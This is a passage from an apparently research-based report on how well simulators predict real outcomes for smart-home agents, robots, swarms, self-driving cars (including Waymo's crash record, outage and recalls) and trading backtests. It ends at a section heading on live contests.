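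The simulator passed all 240 trials on every check. In the real home, every light eventually reached the requested state, so the final check also passed in all 240. But the software's record was wrong in 20 trials, the camera recorded failures in 42, and the check on reported completion failed in all 240. The camera failures were lamps still lit a fraction of a second after the command to switch off. The false-clearance rate for the same simulator and lamps was therefore 0%, 8%, 17.5% or 100%, depending on the check.

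Zhan and colleagues chose lamps partly because they could not safely rehearse failures with burners. A lamp that goes out slightly late does no harm, but the delay could matter more in a home with several agents. If one agent switches a heater off and another reads the heater's state a tenth of a second later, the second agent may act on wrong information, even though both agents passed their own tests.

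Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which simulated passes would fail. They sorted their measured trials by the kind of check, the action and the route that the command took through the system. If k of n passes in a group had failed in the real home, they set the risk for that group at

(k + ½)/(n + 1).

Three failures in ten passes give a risk of 0.32, and no failures in ten give 0.05 instead of zero. This risk profile was fixed before it was tested on a new route, in which opening or closing a door triggered a lamp. The passes on this route came from a copy of the home's own software with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the test shows whether the profile can predict failures in that copy.

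They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecast | First 3 sessions (36 trials) | Later 8 sessions (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One rate for each route and time of checking | 0.162 | 0.200 |
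| Past delays of each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Fixed risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting the pass gave the worst forecast both times. The profile beat the cruder rates in all eleven sessions, but in seven of the later eight it did worse than a simple lookup of each device's past delays. Zhan and colleagues controlled the room's light with curtains in those sessions, and suggest that memorised delays work best when conditions stay the same. The later sessions also add less evidence than eight independent ones would, because they all took place on one day and six produced exactly the same pattern of results.

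A second simulator, S5-HES, did not help. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with 160 stored results from the real home, and the two gave the same result in every case that both could evaluate. S5-HES could not evaluate the 40 earliest checks because it advances in steps of a tenth of a second. Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the rate of failures on camera from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but only because those 40 cases dropped out. The theoretical argument for using several simulators depends on them erring in different directions, and here they made the same errors.

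The failure rates probably don't carry over to other homes. In 200 trials at two other sites, the software's record was never wrong, because the devices there updated it only after confirming that they had acted. However, the cameras there were too slow to check the record in the first fraction of a second. How often a test that passes in simulation fails in a real home therefore depends on equipment details that the simulator may leave out.

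Pairing also becomes harder when a language model chooses the actions, because the agent may act differently in simulation and in reality, leaving the tester no matched pair to compare. An agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out followed the intended scenario in all 32 physical trials, and the camera recorded 12 failures. A different agent, which chose its actions one at a time, followed the scenario in 52% to 88% of runs, depending on the simulator. The same agent followed it every time with another model and provider.

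### A perfect copy of the rules and a failed transfer

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) found that almost none of an agent's performance in simulation carried over to a physical setup. They wanted a cheap physical test for agents that control networked devices, and chose the video game Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1. An agent trained in simulation scored 11.6 there, but only 0.02 when it had to watch a screen through a camera and press keys on an emulated keyboard.

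The rules of the game were the same in both settings, so the simulated physics did not cause the failure. In a further test with the camera but without the separate keyboard, and with the game still waiting for each move, the agent scored 0.006. The camera's image was slightly blurred, dim and distorted, which would hardly trouble a human player but was enough to make the agent fail.

Agents trained on the physical equipment did much better, scoring 0.65 with the camera alone and 0.49 with the full system, but both scores fell to about 0.02 when the researchers shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels. The experiment used one game, one basic learning method and a simulator with no variation in its images, so it shows what can happen when a developer does little to prepare an agent for real sensors. The robot-arm policies had learned from a wide range of real recordings, and Li and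 colleagues had taken care to match the images. This extra preparation probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can make real trials more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run a policy on n tasks in both simulation and reality, and on k further tasks in simulation only. They estimate the policy's average real score as

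average of (real score − β × simulated score) over the n paired tasks + β × average simulated score over the k other tasks,

where β depends on how closely the two scores move together.

Suppose a robot averages 0.60 on 100 real tasks, 0.75 on the same tasks in simulation, and 0.70 on 10,000 other simulated tasks. The 100 paired tasks were apparently a little easier than usual, so with β = 0.8, the method lowers the real average by 0.8 × 0.05, to an estimate of 0.56. The simulated scores are too high, but a constant error doesn't affect the estimate because it appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

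Let ρ be the correlation between simulated and real scores. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the real trials alone, is

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n).

If ρ is 0.8 and simulated runs are plentiful, this comes to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the variance falls by 64%, and 36 real trials combined with simulation give the same precision as 100 real trials alone. If the number of extra simulated runs only equals the number of real ones, the reduction is 32%. Here ρ is the correlation across tasks for a single policy, whereas Kadian and colleagues measured the correlation across policies. A simulator that predicts well which tasks are hard may still predict poorly which policies are good.

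The method's benefit varies widely. For an automated car at intersections, Luo and colleagues used 138 paired recordings and 781 extra simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real values of the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real recordings. For a four-legged robot trying to follow speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by about 0.3%. They then used some of the paired runs to learn a correction from simulated to real results. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because those runs could no longer count towards the estimate.

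The method estimates averages, not the risk of rare failures, and it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the robot will encounter. It would also be hard to apply to collusion or escalation, because developers have few real cases to pair with the simulated ones.

### Swarms, small cars and drones

In a team, a small error in one robot's movement can change which neighbours it meets, so errors can spread even when the developer knows every robot's policy exactly.

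Francesca and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, found a clear rank reversal when they compared two automatic methods of designing software for a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. EvoStick evolved a neural network with few restrictions. Vanilla could only combine ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, with rules for switching between them. EvoStick's swarms performed better in simulation, but Vanilla's performed better in reality. EvoStick, the more flexible method, had probably fitted its software too closely to the simulator.

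Ligot and Birattari (2020), in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap in the automatic design of robot swarms*, reproduced this kind of reversal without any robots. They designed the software in one simulated world and tested it in a different one, which they call a pseudo-reality. They argue that performance can fall in a different world even if that world is no more complex than the first. Developers can run the same cheap check before building anything. It can expose software that depends too heavily on one simulator's details, but only where the two simulators differ. This is why the second smart-home simulator was of so little use.

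An experiment with model cars is more relevant to emergent coordination. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues (2019) trained two automated cars to lead groups of other cars into a roundabout, then moved the policies to a model city at 1:25 scale. In simulation, the automated cars learned to hold traffic back so that the two groups merged smoothly, although nobody had programmed them to do so. They learned this whether or not the researchers added random errors to their observations and actions.

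In the model city, the policy trained with random errors merged smoothly every time, cutting average travel time by 5% and the longest travel time by 22%. The other policy caused severe slowdowns and only occasionally merged acceptably. The simulation had therefore correctly predicted that this coordination was possible, but success in simulation did not show whether a policy would coordinate reliably on physical vehicles.

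Drone trials are limited in a different way, because researchers often test less in reality than in simulation. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained simulated drones to fly in tight formations, avoid moving obstacles and chase a target together. The physical drones, running the same kind of policy without further training, held their positions and swapped places. This is good evidence that the simpler manoeuvres transfer, but it doesn't show whether the more complex teamwork does.

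### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest of these team trials put 100 specially equipped cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. CIRCLES, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, ran the trial to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when drivers brake slightly too hard and those behind them brake harder still. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of a wave and save fuel for the drivers behind it.

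*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes both the simulations and the trial. The simulator placed controlled cars and simulated human drivers behind a lead car that replayed speeds the team had recorded on the same highway. In the heaviest congestion, it predicted fuel savings of up to 20% across all traffic, with fewer than 5% of the cars under automated control. The team reports a trend towards energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars in the trial, based on roadside camera recordings.

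The two figures are close but not directly comparable, because the simulated figure covers all traffic in the most favourable conditions, while the field figure covers vehicles near the controlled cars. The researchers also calculated other drivers' fuel use from their vehicles' movements with an energy model instead of measuring it, so an error in that model could affect both figures in the same way.

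Daily changes in traffic, weather and crashes made the comparison even harder, and nobody could rerun the same morning without the controlled cars. The researchers found that drivers used less fuel the closer they were behind a controlled car, as one would expect from the simulation. But drivers close behind such a car may differ from those further back in other ways, such as their lane or the congestion around them. The trial is therefore better evidence for the predicted direction of the effect than for its size, and it couldn't establish how much fuel the 100 cars saved on the highway as a whole.

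A closed track avoids this problem. Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, had about 20 people drive around a ring and compared the traffic before and after one car began to control its speed to smooth the flow. Fuel use fell by about 40%. The cars and drivers stayed the same, which makes the comparison much cleaner, but the ring had a single lane and no exits. On a highway, drivers can change lanes and move into the gap that a speed-controlled car leaves in front of it.

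The controlled cars on Interstate 24 also had a common purpose. If competing companies had supplied them, each company might have preferred to let the others' cars leave the gaps and absorb the waves, and might have updated its software after seeing what they did. A week of driving with one group's controllers could not test for such behaviour. The roundabout and swarm experiments were smaller, with tasks lasting minutes at most, and their robots also had fixed goals and no reason to compete. Collusion and escalation need agents that can gain at someone else's expense and have time to respond to one another. Even a perfect match between simulation and reality in these trials would therefore be little evidence that a testbed can predict either.

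## Self-driving cars: simulated traffic and the record on public roads

Unlike the robots in those trials, which all worked for the same team, a self-driving car shares the road with people who have their own destinations and, in some cities, with hundreds of other self-driving cars. Developers test its software in simulations made from recordings of real traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has also driven more than 270 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. There is a lot of evidence from both simulation and the road, but connecting the two is difficult.

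### From a recording to a simulated drive

*NuPlan* (2021) introduced a public simulator that now draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The simulator sets up a 15-second scene from a road map and the recorded position, direction and speed of each road user. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path, uses this information to propose one. A simple model of the car calculates where it would move, the scene advances by a fraction of a second, and the planner chooses again. At the end, the simulator scores the drive on progress, comfort, speed and closeness to a collision. The score usually falls to zero if the car causes a crash or leaves the road. Because the planner receives the true position of everything around it,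 these tests leave out errors by cameras and other sensors.

In an open-loop test, the recording plays back, including the tested car's movements, and the planner only predicts where the car will go. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, and the other road users either repeat their recorded movements or respond to the car according to a rule.

Replayed traffic becomes misleading once the tested car behaves differently from the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded driver went straight through a junction with another car 15 metres behind, but the tested car stops there for a pedestrian. The replayed car behind keeps going and hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked. *NuPlan* attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to traffic that doesn't react. Replay can also hide faults. Two cautious cars on a real road may each wait for the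 other to go first, but a replayed car never waits for the tested car, so this standoff cannot occur in replay.

In nuPlan's reactive traffic, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for keeping a safe distance. A vehicle travelling at speed v, at a distance d behind the one ahead, accelerates at

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^k − (m/d)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the target speed, m the safety margin and k a constant. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, m = 10 m and k = 4, a car travelling at 7.5 m/s speeds up by about 0.7 m/s² if the car ahead is 20 metres away, and slows by about 0.6 m/s² if it is 8 metres away. This car reacts when the tested car brakes, but it never waves anyone through or loses patience.

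Reactive traffic therefore removes one error but adds others. Dauner and colleagues replayed the human driver's route in 1,118 scenes. The route scored 94 out of 100 in recorded traffic and 80 in reactive IDM traffic. The tested car took the same route both times, so the difference came from how the other vehicles moved.

### Predicting a driver and driving

Most learned planners train on the task that an open-loop test measures, which is predicting where the human driver went next. Dauner and colleagues compared this skill with closed-loop driving:

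| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Among the planners other than PDM-Hybrid, those that predicted the human driver best tended to drive worst, with a correlation of about −0.9 between open-loop scores and scores in reactive traffic. PDM-Open predicted best of all, although its only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent movement. A planner can therefore get the top open-loop score while ignoring every other road user, so such a test is nearly useless for studying how agents interact.

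This is partly because errors accumulate. In one scene, PDM-Open correctly predicted the human driver's lane, but once its predictions controlled the car, it extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. IDM drove safely in the same scene, although it chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score.

The controller that steers the simulated car uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, whereas the open-loop score covers 8 seconds. PDM-Hybrid takes those first 2 seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a learned model to correct the rest. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the driving scores unchanged. Much of the open-loop score therefore depends on parts of the plan that don't affect how the car drives.

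*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) later reported the same weakness in learned planners. It also warns that reactive traffic may favour the IDM planner, because the other vehicles follow a similar rule. This advantage looks small in Dauner and colleagues' results, where IDM scored 77 in reactive traffic and 76 in replayed traffic, and no planner's score changed by more than 4 points. But close agreement between two simulations doesn't show that either predicts what happens on a road.

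### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real car. They laser-scanned and photographed GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a digital twin detailed enough to include cracks in the road surface. They then simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The car ran a 2019 version of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

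A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing, and how long they paused. Fremont and colleagues counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. They chose seven of the tests and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

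Two of the seven tests had been unsafe in simulation. The car was also unsafe in 5 of their 8 track runs, and in one it hit the dummy. The other five tests had been safe in simulation, and the car was safe in 14 of their 15 track runs. In the remaining run, it missed the dummy by 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The estimated risk of a false clearance, where a test is safe in simulation but the car is unsafe on the track, is therefore 1 in 15, or about 7%. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be from below 1% to about 32%, and even that range assumes that repeats of the same test are independent.

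The simulation was good at predicting what could go wrong, and so at finding dangerous situations to try on the track. It was less suited to predicting how often they would occur, because it gave one result per test, while track results varied widely between runs of the same test. One test was unsafe in two of its four track runs. In another, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres.

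Fremont and colleagues also fed the pedestrian's actual timing from several track runs back into the simulator. The real and simulated paths still differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point, on a measure that combines errors in position and timing. Five repeats of the same simulation also differed from each other, though by less, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator did not behave identically each time.

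They attribute the collision to Apollo failing to detect the dummy for at least a second. A nuPlan test could not have revealed this fault, because nuPlan gives the planner everyone's position. In four of the other five unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. This switching could be worse with a real pedestrian, who might respond to each change, whereas the dummy followed a fixed path.

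### How realistic simulated road users are

Testing that kind of mutual response requires simulated road users that behave like people. Waymo runs a public contest to build them, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), entrants simulate the next 8 seconds of a recorded scene with up to 128 road users and submit 32 possible continuations.

The score depends on how probable those versions make the recorded outcome. For example, if a car actually travelled at 9 m/s, a simulator that put it between 8 and 10 m/s in nearly every version would score well on speed. The challenge makes similar comparisons for acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and leaving the road, and combines them into a number between 0 and 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more than distance because they are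 critical to safety. The organisers revise the formula every year. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), they added traffic-light violations in 2025.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a simulator whose vehicles follow fixed rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that the learned model SMART-R1 scored 0.7855 on the 2025 test. The scoring formula changed between the two tests, so the exact difference is unreliable, but it is large enough to suggest that learned models imitate ordinary traffic better than SUMO's rules do.

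A model that imitates human traffic more realistically can still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it crashed more and completed fewer tasks.

The score can also penalise simulated drivers for being careful. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recording in which measurement noise makes a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. Simulated drivers that stayed on the road lost points for differing from the recording. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of scenes. A simulator for testing should include human mistakes, so the lower score would be fair if the human had really hit the kerb, but in these scenes the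 score rewards simulated drivers for reproducing sensor errors.

Testers also need to make simulated road users behave unusually, which seems to reduce realism to some extent. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* presents a model that lets testers adjust how road users behave. It scored 0.7145, and most models at the top of the leaderboard lack such controls.

The score is even less informative about rare interactions. It is an average over scenes, so getting one scene in a thousand completely wrong lowers it by at most 0.001. A standoff between two cars that happens that rarely would barely affect the ranking, and an 8-second scene would probably end before anyone could tell that the cars were stuck. The challenge also doesn't compare a driving system's performance among these simulated road users with its performance on the road, so it measures fidelity but not predictivity.

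### Learned world models

Some simulators now generate both the movement of traffic and what the car's sensors would detect. One is the Waymo World Model, announced in February and based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It produces matching camera images and laser measurements, and engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, other road users or the weather.

If the tested car turns into a street that the original car only passed, a simulation reconstructed from recordings lacks images of much of what the car would see, and the picture breaks down. A learned model fills in the missing parts using patterns learned from other streets. Researchers can then test, for instance, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first.

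But nobody recorded what would have happened if the car had gone first, so the model's answer can't be checked. A convincing image of the street doesn't show that the other driver would have braked. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no figures on how well results in the model match results on the road. Waymo also acknowledges that long simulations are harder to keep stable, and presents a more efficient version of the model for them.

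The intersection test in Sim2Val comes closer to the evidence needed, with a near-perfect correlation between simulated and real distances. But it covered only one automated car and one measure, and the correlation could be much lower for new software that drives differently or when the other vehicles are also automated.

### What the crash record measures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo calculates a reduction of 55 (95%), which works out to about 3 instead of about 58. Both counts include crashes that were someone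 else's fault.

An independent study supports the direction of this result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

It is hard to tell how much the simulator contributes to Waymo's safety record, because the company also tests cars with safety drivers, chooses where and when they operate, employs people to assist them remotely, and changes the software after incidents. In April 2026, for example, its safety committee restricted freeway driving after cars entered construction zones. That restriction may have prevented crashes that no simulation had predicted. With careful road testing, a company with a poor simulator could have the same low crash total as one whose simulator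 predicts everything.

A better test would be to record a predicted crash rate for each software release and compare it with the actual rate, but this would be slow. Reliably distinguishing a release from one that is 20% safer takes roughly 180 injury crashes. At 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, each release would have to drive about 265 million miles, nearly as far as the whole fleet has driven so far. Near misses and hard braking happen more often, so they would give an answer sooner if they predict crashes. Even then, the test would cover only releases that passed in simulation, so it could find unsafe releases that were wrongly cleared but not safe ones that were wrongly rejected.

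The record also covers some conditions better than others. On an earlier version of its safety page, Waymo described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, which exclude freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, and in five of its 13 operating areas. Crash totals also leave out cases where a car stops safely but blocks an ambulance.

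### Robotaxis that hold each other up

In 2024, Waymo robotaxis interfered with each other harmlessly in a San Francisco car park, where they repeatedly honked at one another at night. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which is useful around human drivers, and it changed the software to stop the honking. The public record does not show whether Waymo had simulated a car park full of its own cars.

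The power cut of 20 December 2025 had more serious effects. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

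Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, and a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area affected by the power cut. An employee of the city's emergency department spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

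Waymo employs about 70 remote assistants, and such a service can become overloaded suddenly. In an invented example, 70 assistants serve a fleet of 800 cars and each take a minute to answer a request. If a moving car needs help every 15 minutes, about 50 requests arrive each minute, and every car gets an immediate answer. If it needs help every 2 minutes, the assistants can keep only 140 cars moving. They are helping another 70 at any moment, and the remaining 590 each wait more than eight minutes for an assistant. A developer who simulated one car at a time, with an assistant always free, would see only short pauses in both cases.

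The real queue may have been worse than calculated. The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith argues that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that poor handling of excess requests could cause delays to spiral, though Waymo has not published enough detail to check this.

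Waymo had clearly prepared for a dark traffic signal, and says that its confirmation procedure worked in smaller outages. Neither its explanation nor the two accounts of the later city hearing mentions simulation, so it is unclear whether Waymo had simulated a citywide outage or a whole fleet sharing one group of assistants. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. A useful simulation of this failure would have needed to include the fleet, the assistants and the congested streets, but not realistic images. Even a crude model of the queue might have revealed the problem if someone had thought to test a large enough outage.

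### Floods and construction closures

More information is public about the simulation of floods. Waymo's February announcement of its world model included a simulated cul-de-sac under standing water. In May 2026, the company recalled its software because a car on a faster road could slow down without stopping when it detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo could therefore simulate a flood before it reported this fault, but that doesn't show it had tested a flood on a fast road. The announcement's example was a quiet cul-de-sac, and the announcement doesn't report how the car's software responded.

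NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and updated it to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them.

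Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo began returning to freeways in late June and announced the return of public service a month later. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides elsewhere too. Waymo says the events on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

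Waymo's safety process as a whole gave a false clearance, because it approved the updated software and another failure of the same general kind followed. The simulator gave a false clearance only if the updated software had passed simulated closures like the one on Route 101, and neither the recall report nor Inquisitr's account mentions simulation. The update may still have made failures rarer, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it.

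The failures also clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 5 November. Such clusters are to be expected when cars run the same software. A simulation with one car could find a shared fault, but predicting the danger to road workers would also require estimating how many cars would reach the closure before someone stopped them.

Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to California's freeways. It may still test on highways in other states with safety operators at the wheel. If it simulated specific closures, then drove through them under supervision and published both sets of results, outsiders could directly estimate the false-clearance risk for such closures.

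## Trading agents: backtests and simulated markets against live results

Trading offers far more comparisons between simulated and later results than driving does, because exchanges record every trade and a developer can rerun years of them in minutes. In such a run, called a backtest, the strategy trades on past prices and the developer adds up what it would have earned. In paper trading, the strategy places fictitious orders based on live prices, so it cannot benefit from hindsight. An agent-based market simulator fills an artificial exchange with trading programs whose orders set the price, and uses no recorded trades.

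### What recorded prices leave out

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to buy and sell. Suppose that the last trade in a share was at $10.00 and that the book looks like this:

| Offers to sell | Offers to buy |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $10.00 | 200 shares at $9.98 |
| 200 shares at $10.02 | 300 shares at $9.95 |
| 300 shares at $10.05 | 500 shares at $9.90 |

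An agent that buys 500 shares takes the first two offers and part of the third, and pays $5,014. If it sells immediately, it receives $4,981 and loses $33. A simple backtest fills both orders at the last price, $10.00, and shows no loss. A strategy that trades often, with an expected gain of 0.3% each time, would look profitable in that backtest but lose money on the exchange.

A more careful backtest can work out those costs from the recorded book, but the recorded traders, like the cars in replayed traffic, cannot react to the agent. In a real market, some traders might refill the book at $10.00. Others might suspect that the buyer knows something they don't and raise their prices, and programs that follow trends might start buying too. Paper trading cannot show these reactions either. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1, a start-up that runs trading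 contests for language models, gives this as one reason for using real money.

Assumptions about how orders fill can also change which strategy looks best. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran twelve policies, five of them based on language models, on identical artificial price paths and ranked them by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary. In one setting, every order filled immediately at the current price. In the other, orders arrived late, cost more and sometimes failed. Between the two settings, the order changed for 6 of the 66 pairs of policies in calm markets and 26 in volatile ones, where all five language-model policies moved up. Delays and costs were enough to reorder the policies, since the simulated accounts were too small to move prices noticeably. But each run had only twelve decisions, and the volatile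 result came from a market with two assets. With ten assets, the two rankings were much more similar.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Developers rarely run just one backtest. They try many versions of a strategy and keep the best, which makes its score misleading even if the simulator is perfect. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of about zero, but luck can give it a higher score. Over T years, the typical size of this luck in an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√T, or 1 for a single year. A worthless strategy therefore has about a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2 in a one-year backtest. If a developer tries N independent ones, the chance that the best scores above 2 is

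1 − 0.977^N,

which is about 21% for 10 strategies and 90% for 100. The average score of the winner also rises:

| Worthless strategies tried | Average best score, 1 year | Average best score, 5 years | Average later score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves the general result and points out that analysts seldom report how many versions of a strategy they tried, which leaves investors unable to correct for that number. The versions tend to resemble each other, so a hundred may count as only ten independent attempts. But a computer can easily test millions, as Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) note in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*.

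The best-known test of this problem is *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). It compared backtests of 888 trading strategies, written by amateurs and professionals on the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of results on later prices. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation of at most about 0.16. A strategy's volatility and its largest loss from a peak were better predictors. The more backtests a developer had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of its backtested ones, as expected from the calculation above.

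The correlation is weak partly because six months of returns contain a lot of luck. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios typically differed by 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month Sharpe ratios. Wiecki and colleagues also trained a model on many features of each backtest. It explained 17% of the variation among strategies held out of training, more than the backtest Sharpe ratio alone did. The backtests therefore contained useful information, but very little of it was in the Sharpe ratio, the score that developers usually advertise. Results on later prices also don't show how the market would respond to the orders, so this comparison mainly measures overfitting.

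Professional strategies show a similar drop. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted. Performance fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and the live period.

### Models that remember the test period

A language model's training data may cover the period on which a developer tests it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69, and 75% of its answers had the right direction. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

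*DatedGPT* (2026) estimates how much knowledge of the future can add to a backtest by comparing models trained only on text from before the test period with versions also trained on later text. This knowledge raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third family of models showed no such pattern.

Careless dating of news can also introduce hindsight into a backtest, even when no language model is involved. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. When the backtest used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07%. Many headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded on news before it was published.

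With those leaks controlled, Wang ran six models 91 times through a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

The agents' behaviour was easier to control than their profits. An instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced the share of one agent's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. A developer could reasonably expect a backtest to predict this kind of effect better than it predicts returns, but the experiment did not continue into live trading.

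### Live contests

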